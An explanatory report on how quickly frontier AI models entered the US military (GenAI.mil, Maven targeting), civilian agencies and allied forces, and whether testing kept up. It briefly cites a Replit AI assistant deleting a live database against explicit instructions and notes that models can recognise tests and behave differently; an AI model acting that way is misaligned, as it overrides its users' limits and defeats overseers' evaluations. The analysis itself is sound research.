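# How fast frontier AI models entered government, the military and critical infrastructure, and whether testing kept up

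## What does it mean to put a frontier model into a critical system, and what would show that it can be trusted there?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Only a few companies build them, and the best known are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Most people know them as chatbots that answer questions and draft text. Since 2024 they have also come into use in defence networks, government offices and banks and, more slowly, in the organisations that run power, water and hospitals.

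A system is critical if its failure can hurt people who never chose to use it. Some critical systems control physical machinery through computers that engineers call operational technology (OT). *Operational technology* (2016), a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines OT as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do, such as industrial controls and transport systems. A water company has OT in its pumping stations and ordinary computers in its head office. A model that drafts letters at head office is used in the water sector but plays no part in running the pumps.

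"A utility has adopted AI" can mean very little or a great deal, and so can "the model has been tested". Judging a deployment requires measuring how deeply the organisation has integrated the model and what anyone knew about the model's behaviour at that point.

### Seven stages of integration

Take an invented federal agency that inspects dams. It brings in a frontier model over two and a half years.

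| Stage | What happens at the agency | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | The developer's usage policy and the agency's own rules both allow the work | March 2024 |
| Contracted | The agency signs an agreement to buy the service | September 2024 |
| Authorised | An official accepts the security risk of running it on the agency's network | February 2025 |
| Available | Staff can log in | April 2025 |
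| In routine use | Inspectors draft most of their reports with it | November 2025 |
| Able to act | The model can open repair orders and move inspection dates | May 2026 |
| Depended on | The agency has disbanded its report-checking team, so removing the model would be slow and costly | September 2026 |

The date on which the agency adopted the model depends on what counts as adoption. The press release goes out with the contract in September 2024. A survey of inspectors would put adoption in November 2025, and someone worried about a model postponing an inspection by itself would put it in May 2026. Adoption is even harder to date in real agencies, because staff use chatbots on their own phones before anyone permits it, and suppliers add models to software that the agency bought years ago.

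The rules on how a model may be used can change without any change in the technology. In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a new AI strategy that orders officials to write "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services within 180 days (Defense One, 2026). Under that wording, military use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that applies to force in general.

NIST's *security authorization to operate* defines an authorization to operate (ATO) as a senior official's decision to let an information system run and to explicitly accept the risk, based on an agreed set of security and privacy controls. An ATO does not certify how a model behaves. NIST's *authorization to use* describes how an official can accept a system by relying on another organization's paperwork. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy memo, quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military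 AI in Strategy Document*, calls for rapid reciprocity between authorizations, so that one security review can clear a system for many networks.

The Pentagon also grades cloud systems by the sensitivity of the data they hold. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* lists four Impact Levels (IL). IL2 covers information cleared for public release, IL4 covers controlled unclassified information, IL5 adds national security systems, and IL6 covers classified information up to secret. The Pentagon's agreements of May 2026 also name an IL7, for work at higher classifications. A higher level does not mean that anybody tested the model more thoroughly.

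Moving a model from one stage to the next can take a long time. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). The January memo sets a goal of making models available within 30 days of public release, so any testing between release and availability would have to fit into that time.

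The risk changes most when a model gains the ability to act. An agent is a model with tools that let it run code or change records as well as produce text. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recalls that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. An inspector may catch a bad paragraph drafted by the dam agency's model, but if the model can also move inspection dates, a mistake could leave a dam uninspected.

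Dependence is the stage whose start is hardest to date, because nobody announces it. An agency may discover that it depends on a model only when it tries to stop using it.

### Trustworthy behaviour

A model behaves in a trustworthy way if it does what its authorised users intend and stays within the scope they have permitted, with a known failure rate, in the setting where it is used, including under rare and hostile conditions. The failure rate must be known so that people can plan around it. An inspector can allow for a gauge that misreads one time in a thousand, but not for one whose error rate nobody has measured. Hostile conditions matter because a frontier model reads whatever people put in front of it, including documents in which somebody has hidden instructions.

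The Pentagon's current leadership defines the goal differently. In a speech reported by Air University, Hegseth said that responsible AI now means "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department. These are worthwhile aims, but a model could meet all of them and still close the wrong repair order one time in fifty without anyone knowing the error rate.

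Better models won't necessarily solve this on their own. They fail less on average, but a buyer also needs to know how consistent a model is when it repeats the same task, and the average doesn't show that. Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton, measure consistency by running each task several times. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 when it always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. They then average over all tasks.

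Two agents can both get 90% of their work right but differ in consistency. If an agent completes the same nine tasks out of ten every time and always fails the tenth, its consistency is 1, and the dam agency soon finds the failing task and gives it to a person. If an agent instead succeeds nine times in ten on every task, its consistency is 0.64, and the agency can't safely leave any task unsupervised. A benchmark that reports only accuracy gives both agents the same score.

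The Princeton group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions and injected faults into the tools. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, and barely at all on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks. Most of the models handled tool faults well, but many still had trouble when the same request was reworded. The newest models broke rules much less often, and their stated confidence matched their results more closely.

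This is good evidence that competence doesn't automatically bring reliability. It is weak evidence about how any of these models would perform in a ministry or a control room, since the study used only two benchmarks, one agent set-up for each, and no attackers. A model that never failed would be perfectly consistent. But aviation regulators aim for one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, according to the same paper, and none of the study's results come close to showing that level of reliability. Even a model that finishes every task may finish some of them in ways nobody authorised.

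How much reliability is enough depends on the stage. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. A person who reviews each draft can catch errors, but that check is lost when the model's output is itself the action.

### Why older test methods do not carry over

Ordinary software is hard to test, but testers have a specification to test it against. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats older, rule-based AI the same way, because people wrote its rules and standard software testing applies. Physical machines have a further advantage. An aircraft has a performance envelope, the range of altitudes, speeds and weather in which it should work. Its behaviour changes smoothly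 within that range, so testers can try a few points and estimate the rest. They also know where its behaviour stops changing smoothly, for instance near the speed of sound.

In systems that learn from data, a small change in input can cause a sudden, large change in output. Failures can occur anywhere in the operating envelope, not just at its edges, and usually no theory predicts where. Statistical test designs that fill in the gaps between tested points therefore tend to make such systems look more predictable than they are. The guidebook recommends testing average and worst-case performance separately, and actively searching for failures in the worst-case tests.

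General-purpose models add further difficulties. They have no complete specification, because nobody can list everything that a model for drafting, coding, translating and advising ought to do. Their input can be any text a user types or any document the model can open. People also use them for work that their developers never trained them to do. According to the guidebook, ChatGPT's ability to write programs somewhat surprised its makers. Testers therefore have to check both how well a model does its assigned job and which other jobs it can do reliably.

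A test result applies only to the version tested, and vendors change their models after testing. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary of the January memo, describes a steady delivery schedule with vendors, built around the 30-day goal. If a new version replaces the old one before the test report arrives, the buyer gets results for a model it no longer uses. Monitoring in service could fill part of that gap, but according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of ten officials on military AI projects told congressional auditors they did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.

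The Department of Defense guidebook called the testing of generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) "still in its infancy". The Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2025), which does research for the Pentagon, built test set-ups for generative AI and for a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories. It found the job fairly straightforward for the classifier but concluded that generative AI needs more research.

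### Five kinds of evidence

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and the score is the share that a model gets right. The version of GAIA in the Princeton study has 165 tasks that call for web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Such scores are inexpensive to produce and good for ranking, so a buyer can use them to choose which models to try, but they are poor guides to how a model will do a particular job. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warned that technical measures may not track operational performance directly. Benchmarks also contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* says the Pentagon lacks standard, enforceable safety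 benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses.

A security authorization concerns the system around the model. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes the Pentagon's cloud rules as a way to assess the "security posture" of a service. The dam agency can learn from such a review who is able to log in, where its data is stored and how the supplier protects it. The agency needs to know these things, but they don't show whether the model will misread the width of a crack, because two models that behave quite differently can run behind identical controls.

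Developers also run safety evaluations on their own models before release, and usually publish some of the results in a document called a system card. No one else has earlier or deeper access to the model. But developers choose the tests for a product they sell, and they lack expertise in critical systems such as dams. Rabanser and colleagues observe that AI safety testing has concentrated on whether models comply with harmful requests or flatter their users. Such tests don't measure the damage a model does when it fails at a legitimate task. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it.

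An outside evaluation removes the conflict of interest. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test frontier models for their governments, and private firms do similar work. Their findings depend on how much access and time they get, and they cannot test a model in the buyer's setting unless the buyer supplies it. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made an early attempt to supply that setting. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that in February 2024 the office gave Scale AI a one-year contract to build a testing framework for language models, with question sets for military work such as organising the findings of after-action reports. The contract shows that a way to test models was planned, but not how any model performed.

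An operational test puts the system in front of the people who will use it, in conditions close to the real ones. In the US military the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees this work independently of the offices that buy the equipment. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out what testers of an AI system should examine:

- how often the system performs its assigned tasks correctly, and how often it performs tasks that nobody intended
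- whether users can predict what it will do, and notice and react when it does something else
- how it performs on data that the testers have kept from the developer
- whether its performance changes after a model update

Of the five, this comes closest to the definition of trustworthy behaviour. But it is slow, it covers only the conditions that the testers thought to include, and a short trial can easily miss a rare failure. The more immediate problem is that in December 2024 the Pentagon's detailed manual for testing AI in operation excluded generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, until test procedures for it matured.

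Comparing the stages with the evidence shows a gap in the dam agency's record. When it signed in September 2024, it had benchmark scores and a system card. By February 2025 it also had a security authorization. Suppose it then ran a good trial with inspectors in the summer of 2025, before the model became routine. That trial covered only drafting. When the model gained the power to move inspection dates in May 2026, the agency had plenty of evidence, but none about that use.

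Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to four contracts that the Pentagon gave to frontier AI developers in 2025, because testing and risk assessment typically take far longer than those awards did. She may well be right about the time, but a buyer that signs before testing has mostly put money at risk, and it can still test before staff start using the model. Her objection is much stronger if the tests are still missing when staff rely on the model, or when the model can take actions. Judging a deployment therefore requires knowing which of the five kinds of evidence existed at each stage and date, and whether it concerned the version and use in question.

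## How fast did frontier models enter the military?

Frontier models reached the US military by two routes. Office staff got them through GenAI.mil, a web portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 for its roughly three million military personnel, civilians and contractors. Intelligence and operations staff got them inside classified software, above all Palantir's Maven Smart System, which commanders use to find and strike targets. The large user numbers and most of the press releases are about GenAI.mil. A model's mistakes could do far more harm in Maven, but there is much less public evidence about how people use models there.

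### Developers change their rules

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" work. That month the company deleted the phrase, and The Intercept reported the change within days. OpenAI kept a rule against using its service to harm people or develop weapons. It said some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, create.

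Meta followed in November 2024, when it allowed US defence and national security agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models. Anyone can download and run these models, but Meta's terms of use had ruled out military work. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence chatbot on an older version of Llama without Meta's permission. A policy change is therefore a good guide to when US agencies could openly use a downloadable model, but not to when any military first tried one.

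Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS) went further in the same month, announcing that defence and intelligence agencies could use Anthropic's Claude models inside Palantir's platform. The models ran on AWS servers, in an environment already accredited for IL6, the level for secret data. A new supplier normally has to win a contract, pass a security review and then find users. Palantir already had the accreditation and the customers, so Claude could move through several of these stages almost at once. This was more than a year before most Pentagon staff could use a frontier model on an office computer.

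Only about 80,000 Defense Department staff were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office in January 2025, according to James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense. He described their tools as "homebrew" models from the Air Force's research laboratory and other places (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The department had spent almost 18 months studying the technology through a group called Task Force Lima before it endorsed further investment.

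### The contracts of 2025

In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave OpenAI a contract with a ceiling of $200 million. In July it gave contracts with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok. Breaking Defense reported that the four contracts would reach $800 million only if the office exercised all its options, "which isn't guaranteed". The July headlines, including Breaking Defense's own *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, made the full amount sound guaranteed.

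A ceiling is the most the government can spend under an agreement. The government commits money in smaller amounts as it orders work, and it can stop ordering. When the Pentagon published its notice of the OpenAI contract, it had committed just under $2 million, about 1% of the ceiling. Even the full $800 million would have been less than a thousandth of the department's annual budget of roughly $1 trillion.

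The awards show that the Pentagon had chosen its suppliers by the middle of 2025, but they are poor evidence that anybody was using the models for much. The CDAO said the money was for "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas", so it was already planning for models that could take actions when most of its staff were still five months away from having a chatbot.

### Counting the users of GenAI.mil

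GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with one product, a version of Google's Gemini for government. It could handle controlled unclassified information, material that isn't secret but that the department doesn't release to the public. Joint Base San Antonio republished the official account of the launch. Hegseth emailed everyone to say the tool was live on their desktops, and posters around the Pentagon said it was legitimate. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* quotes his letter to the force, in which he said he expected every member of the department to log in.

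People took up GenAI.mil quickly. By early February 2026, 1.1 million people had used the portal, a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop. On 1 May the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) reported over 1.3 million users, tens of millions of prompts and hundreds of thousands of agents in five months, in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) put the total at close to 1.7 million by the start of July, and Mazol still put it at 1.7 million on 22 September.

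These counts include everyone who has used the portal at least once, even someone who logged in on the day of Hegseth's email and never returned. The portal gained 1.1 million users in its first eight weeks and about 600,000 in the seven months after that.

Judging by the prompt count, the average user probably used the portal lightly. "Tens of millions" could mean 20 million or 90 million. Spread over 1.3 million people, 20 million prompts would be about 15 each in five months, and 90 million would be about 69 each, or one every other day. The average includes both light and heavy users, and Mazol estimated in September that about half a million people "seem to be using generative AI pretty much every day" for their jobs. That would be one in six of the workforce. Although this is an official's loosely worded estimate, it is the best available evidence that the portal had reached routine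 use.

Two days later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a larger figure from a senior official. It conflicts with Mazol's figure of 1.7 million, since a portal can't have more users in one week than it has had since launch. The two officials may have been counting different things, such as people and sessions. Without a definition from the department, 1.7 million is the safer number, because several earlier counts lead up to it.

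The count of agents has a similar problem. In April a senior official said staff had made 100,000 of them, and about a week later the department reported hundreds of thousands in a release that did not define an agent. In September an official with access to the portal, speaking anonymously, said, "There's no API access to GenAI.mil. I can't build agents." An API is a connection through which other software can call a model. The official also couldn't use GenAI.mil inside an email inbox, and said they had done four hours' worth of government work in 20 minutes on a home computer with a personal subscription to Claude.

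This was one person's experience, and other staff could evidently build something the department calls an agent. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) includes the official's complaint beneath a photograph of a GenAI.mil team training sailors to build agents at Pearl Harbor in July. The most likely explanation is that many of the department's agents are chatbots with saved instructions and a few attached files. Such a tool can help fill in travel forms, but it can't send a message or change a record in another system. If so, the existence of hundreds of thousands of agents is very weak evidence of how far GenAI.mil had progressed to models that can act.

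Some teams built more ambitious tools. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November 2026 that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another agent cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. His task force uses several platforms, including GenAI.mil and Maven. These are the builder's own figures, and they measure time saved, not how often the 90-second report is wrong compared with the 20-minute one.

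The Department of War has sometimes treated a working website as proof of a reliable model. In its February release, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, it cited 100% uptime as evidence of the platform's "proven reliability". Uptime is the share of time for which people can reach a service, and it doesn't measure whether a chatbot's answers are correct.

Staff were meanwhile starting to need the portal for things they used to do elsewhere. On 26 June the CDAO moved GAMECHANGER, the department's tool for searching its own policies, onto GenAI.mil. One official told Vincent that they refused to look at any product from the team that hadn't been through AI at least once. Organisations come to depend on tools through small decisions like these, though neither example shows that the department would struggle without the portal.

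### ChatGPT's long wait

The same February release announced that ChatGPT was coming to GenAI.mil and would be "readily available" to all three million personnel. It turned out to be less readily available than announced.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI wins its contract with the CDAO |
| 9 February 2026 | The Pentagon and OpenAI announce ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, without a launch date |
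| 16 June 2026 | An OpenAI manager says it will arrive in "early July" |
| 31 August 2026 | Staff can log in to a version called ChatGPT Mil |

ChatGPT became available on GenAI.mil 203 days after the announcement. It launched about eight weeks later than the date OpenAI's Mohammed Husain had given at a conference, which Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*. Dating ChatGPT's arrival from the contract would put it more than 14 months too early.

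Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) gives the best account of what happened in between. Engineers had to build a version separate from the commercial product, find computing power for it, and keep track of users with different security conditions. A former defence official who took part in such tests called the process "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, and the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways attackers might get in or the model might get out.

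These are serious checks, and the department deserves credit for letting them delay a launch it had already advertised. But, like any security review, they would not show whether ChatGPT gets a maintenance schedule right, and the department intended the product for that sort of document-heavy work in planning, logistics and administration.

ChatGPT took nearly seven times as long as the 30 days that Hegseth's January memo allows for a new model, even counting only from the announcement. The comparison is a little unfair, because the engineers had to build the environment from scratch and can reuse it for later versions. Those versions may well arrive within a month, though any testing of their behaviour would have to start again.

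Grok's arrival was even easier to misdate. The Pentagon signed an agreement with xAI around the time the portal opened, and its leaders promised the model for "early 2026", according to DefenseScoop. In May, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) said the portal had already expanded to include xAI's product. Yet Nextgov, in its article for 31 August, still found no announcement of a deployment. Later that day, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) confirmed that Grok and ChatGPT were live at IL5. GenAI.mil had offered only one company's models for nearly nine months, while its publicity described a choice of several.

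### Classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks for "lawful operational use". It described all eight as frontier AI companies, using the term loosely. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (whose AI business makes Grok) and the start-up Reflection develop models. Nvidia is mainly a chip company, and Microsoft, AWS and Oracle were included largely because they provide the cloud services that models run on. Anthropic was not included, after a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models.

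Accounts differ on whether IL7 covers data classified above secret. The Pentagon's public guide doesn't list IL7, and the German broadcaster DW reported that IL7 covers data only up to the secret level, like IL6.

Most of the release described what the companies would do, such as "provide resources". Nearly five months later, Mazol was also still describing plans. He said the department was "going to proliferate" frontier models to its secret network, its top-secret network and the closed compartments for its most sensitive programmes. He said the work was held up because the military can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre, and that it was asking Congress to pay for government-owned ones.

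Frontier models were nevertheless already running on classified networks, inside products that had been there for years. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to other companies' models. He said the part that ran through Maven or other Palantir software had moved "months ago", and that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

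His remarks are the clearest public evidence that some classified work had reached dependence, the last stage of integration. An office that only has access to a model can stop using it in an afternoon, but the department still hadn't quite finished removing Anthropic's products more than six months after ordering its staff to do so around the end of February.

By late October the department seemed less confident than it had in the May announcement. On 27 October Michael ordered an advisory board to study how the department can adopt commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* lists the board's questions, which include how vendors get authorisation and accounts, what buildings and computers they need, and whether one security approval could serve several parts of the military. If the department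 had eight working deployments, it would presumably have answers to most of these. The study also covers cloud services in general, so it doesn't prove that the eight agreements had stalled, but it does suggest that carrying them out was harder than signing them.

The Pentagon kept adding new uses anyway. In early October it started a pilot that uses AI to manage how it classifies and handles sensitive information (Lawrence 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). In November it renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. The office's head, Cameron Stanley, said the department had "moved beyond experimental prototypes" (ExecutiveGov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*), and more models were due to join GenAI.mil.

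### What Maven does, and where a language model fits

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 by training software to spot objects in drone video. The system now combines many kinds of data for commanders and analysts. The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* lists drone video, satellite imagery, troop records and supply status, and the system also takes in intelligence reports and maps. The government owns it and Palantir operates it.

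Maven uses several kinds of AI. If a drone films a row of trucks beside a building, a computer-vision model marks each truck and its likely type. Maven places the trucks on a map alongside reports about that spot from other sources, and an analyst decides whether to propose them as a target. Officers can then use the same platform to match the target with an available weapon and send the proposal up for approval. None of this strictly requires a language model, and Maven was doing much of it before ChatGPT existed.

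A language model can read and summarise the reports about the building, answer an analyst's questions and draft the proposal. Officials say the military uses Maven to process about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). They didn't specify how much of that a frontier model handles, but no staff could read that much. In a demonstration that Palantir released in 2023, an operator asked a chat assistant about an enemy unit, and the assistant proposed ways of attacking it.

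Vision models and language models make different mistakes. A vision model might mistake a bus for a missile launcher, but an analyst can catch the error by looking at the picture. A language model's error can be harder to catch. If a report describes a building as a militia headquarters until last spring, when a clinic moved in, the model might summarise it as "militia headquarters". An analyst could catch that only by opening the original report, and analysts use summaries because they don't have time to do that.

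Maven's user base doubled during 2026, from about 50,000 people in January to over 100,000 by September, according to Mazol in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Marine Corps, for example, gave the system to dozens of units in August 2025, but only on the secret network. About 5,500 marines used it in the month before a training summit in August 2026. On 1 October a new licence opened it to every command, including the reserves, on any network where they already had access. By then, the Marines had replaced their manual process for situation reports with a Maven application.

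Maven has also become hard to remove. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a programme of record by the end of September. A programme of record has a regular place in the defence budget, rather than being funded from one experiment to the next. The contract ceiling had risen to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Stanley said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). If the military has switched off those older systems, it can't easily go back to them.

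But depending on Maven is different from depending on one company's language model. The Pentagon replaced the model inside Maven within a few months, while the platform stayed in service and gained users.

### What is confirmed about operations in 2026

American officials credit Maven with a large part in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began at the end of February 2026. They say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, and Stanley said it helped the military strike 13,000 in 38 days. That is about 500 targets a day at the start and about 340 a day over the 38 days.

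These statements come from officials who were praising the system in public. Stanley made his at a conference, where he called the result "magic on the battlefield". The statements confirm that the military used Maven in a war on a very large scale. They don't show how much difference it made, since a campaign of that size would have hit many targets without it. The officials gave the number of strikes, but not how many proposed targets were wrong or how many of those a person caught in time, so their figures can't be used to work out a failure rate.

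Frontier language models were also confirmed to be running inside Maven, the military's main targeting platform, in 2026. Michael, the official responsible, told reporters that Maven's users had seen newer versions of ChatGPT and liked them "a lot better than Anthropic", and that they found Grok much faster than either. Based on his account, at least three companies' models were in Maven that year. He did not describe what the models did there.

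The public knows about the use of frontier models in military operations only from press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the military had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In March, The Washington Post reported that Claude, working within Maven, had helped suggest and rank targets in Iran. Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic would not discuss particular operations.

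The reports are plausible. Michael has said that the Pentagon was relying on one model, and his department was only beginning to remove Claude when the Iran campaign started, so if a frontier model was helping inside Maven in those first days, it was very probably Claude. But "used in the operation" could mean anything from translating an intercepted message to putting a building at the top of a target list. No official has said on the record that a language model chose or ranked a target that the military then struck. On the public evidence, the military was routinely using models to support combat by early 2026, but their part in any particular strike is unproven.

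The limits developers have set would not exclude such a role. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A model that recommends a target to an officer, who then approves the strike, would probably satisfy both conditions. Whether the officer really checks the recommendation depends on how much time is available, and at 500 targets a day there may not be much.

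OpenAI and Pentagon officials also told Nextgov in August that they don't want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. Their statement was about that office portal, not the whole department. Michael's remarks two weeks later were about people using ChatGPT in Maven.

### NATO, Britain and China

NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 for the headquarters that commands the alliance's operations. Its procurement agency announced the purchase in April, said it had taken only six months from stating the requirement, and expected the system to be in use within 30 days. The agency listed large language models among the tools included. The announcement is strong evidence of the purchase because it comes from the buyer. It is weak evidence of use because the start date was only a forecast, like OpenAI's "early July", and NATO did not identify the language models.

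The evidence for Britain is less certain. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir that could be worth up to £750 million over five years, a figure that is again a maximum. Its uses include military planning and targeting. The announcement establishes that the armed forces wanted an AI platform similar to Maven, but not that a frontier model was helping British officers choose targets, because Palantir's software can run many different models. OpenAI also lists cyber defence partnerships with other allies, including Japan, South Korea and Germany, although defending computer networks is very different from targeting.

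The Chinese military publishes no user counts and its officials don't brief trade reporters, so outsiders have to work from procurement notices, patents and research papers. Reuters examined hundreds of these for an investigation published in October 2025. It found about a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models anyone can download, and only one that mentioned its rival Qwen. It also described a military vehicle that the state-owned arms maker Norinco said ran on DeepSeek, and a university team that claimed its DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds.

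A tender shows that someone in the military wanted to buy such a system and had permission to ask, but not that a supplier delivered it or that it worked. The claims about the vehicle and the 48 seconds come from people with something to sell or a paper to publish, and Reuters could not confirm that the products were in service. The evidence suggests that Chinese units were trying to buy DeepSeek-based systems within months of the company's breakthrough in January 2025, roughly when the Pentagon was signing its own contracts. It is quite possible that the Chinese military now uses them routinely, since a downloadable model can be used without an agreement with its developer, but the documents are not enough to establish this.

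## How fast did frontier models reach civilian government?

US civilian agencies could order ChatGPT for a dollar in August 2025, four months before the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, negotiated the price through OneGov, its programme for making software deals on behalf of all agencies at once. Within about a year, most federal employees had access to a frontier model. It is much less clear how many of them use one, and for what.

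### A dollar a year

Before OneGov, an agency that wanted a chatbot for its staff had to find the money and then choose a supplier. Federal agencies start preparing a budget about a year and a half before the financial year begins, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). To pay for a chatbot in October 2025, an agency would ideally have asked for the money in the spring of 2024, before the models it would buy existed. Comparing rival bids could then take many more months.

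A price of $1 let agencies skip both steps, because it needs no line in the budget and is far below the amount at which federal rules call for competing offers. According to GSA's *End of Year OneGov Update* (2025), companies propose these limited-time deals themselves. Agencies then order through the Multiple Award Schedule, a standing catalogue of contracts that GSA has already negotiated. When GSA announced the deal that replaced the $1 ChatGPT offer, Laura Stanton, who runs its purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted "the ability to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition".

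| Product | Opening offer | Terms in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency for a year, from August 2025 | 50% off pay-per-use prices until December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency, from August 2025 to October 2026 | 40% off pay-per-use prices until January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Opening offer runs until February 2027 |
| Grok | $0.42 per agency for 18 months | Opening offer runs until March 2027 |

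The current terms come from GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list whose title uses the Trump administration's new name for AI, "super intelligence". Some later reports, including *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026), describe the Claude offer as $1 per user, but GSA's original announcement said $1 per agency. The price was close to nothing either way, since a department with 100,000 staff would have paid at most $100,000 for the year.

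Not every agency could use the product as soon as the $1 offer was made. A cloud service also needs a security authorisation through FedRAMP, the government's review programme for cloud products, or must at least be in the process of getting one. Claude for Government became generally available only on 30 September 2026, more than a year after the offer, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. Some agencies were using it well before then, and others could reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. The contract can therefore be dated to August 2025, but the date when staff could log in varied by agency.

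Politics also interrupted Claude's adoption. After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to drop their contracts with the company and stop using its software, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The order did not keep Anthropic out of civilian government for long. In October, GSA signed a larger deal with the company that was also open to state and local governments.

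### When the bill arrives

Under the new terms, agencies pay for each token (a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word) that a model reads or writes, with no minimum purchase. An agency that barely uses ChatGPT will pay very little, but one whose staff feed it long case files all day could get a large bill it did not budget for.

Sterling Thomas, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, expects this to slow federal AI use over the next eight to ten months. Agencies have relied heavily on trials and discounts, he said at an event that ExecutiveGov reported on in November 2026, and some private companies already cap each employee's daily token use. At the same event, however, Justin Herman of Cognition, which sells AI coding tools, warned that contracts that charge by consumption tend to increase it, because the supplier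 earns more when its customers use more.

Thomas is probably right about agencies that gave everyone access because it cost nothing. But the slowdown may come later than he expects, since Gemini and Grok will cost less than 50 cents per agency until early 2027 and an agency can move its staff to one of them. Higher prices will also give the government better evidence than it has had so far of whether staff depend on chatbots, since an agency whose staff did would not drop one as soon as it had to pay.

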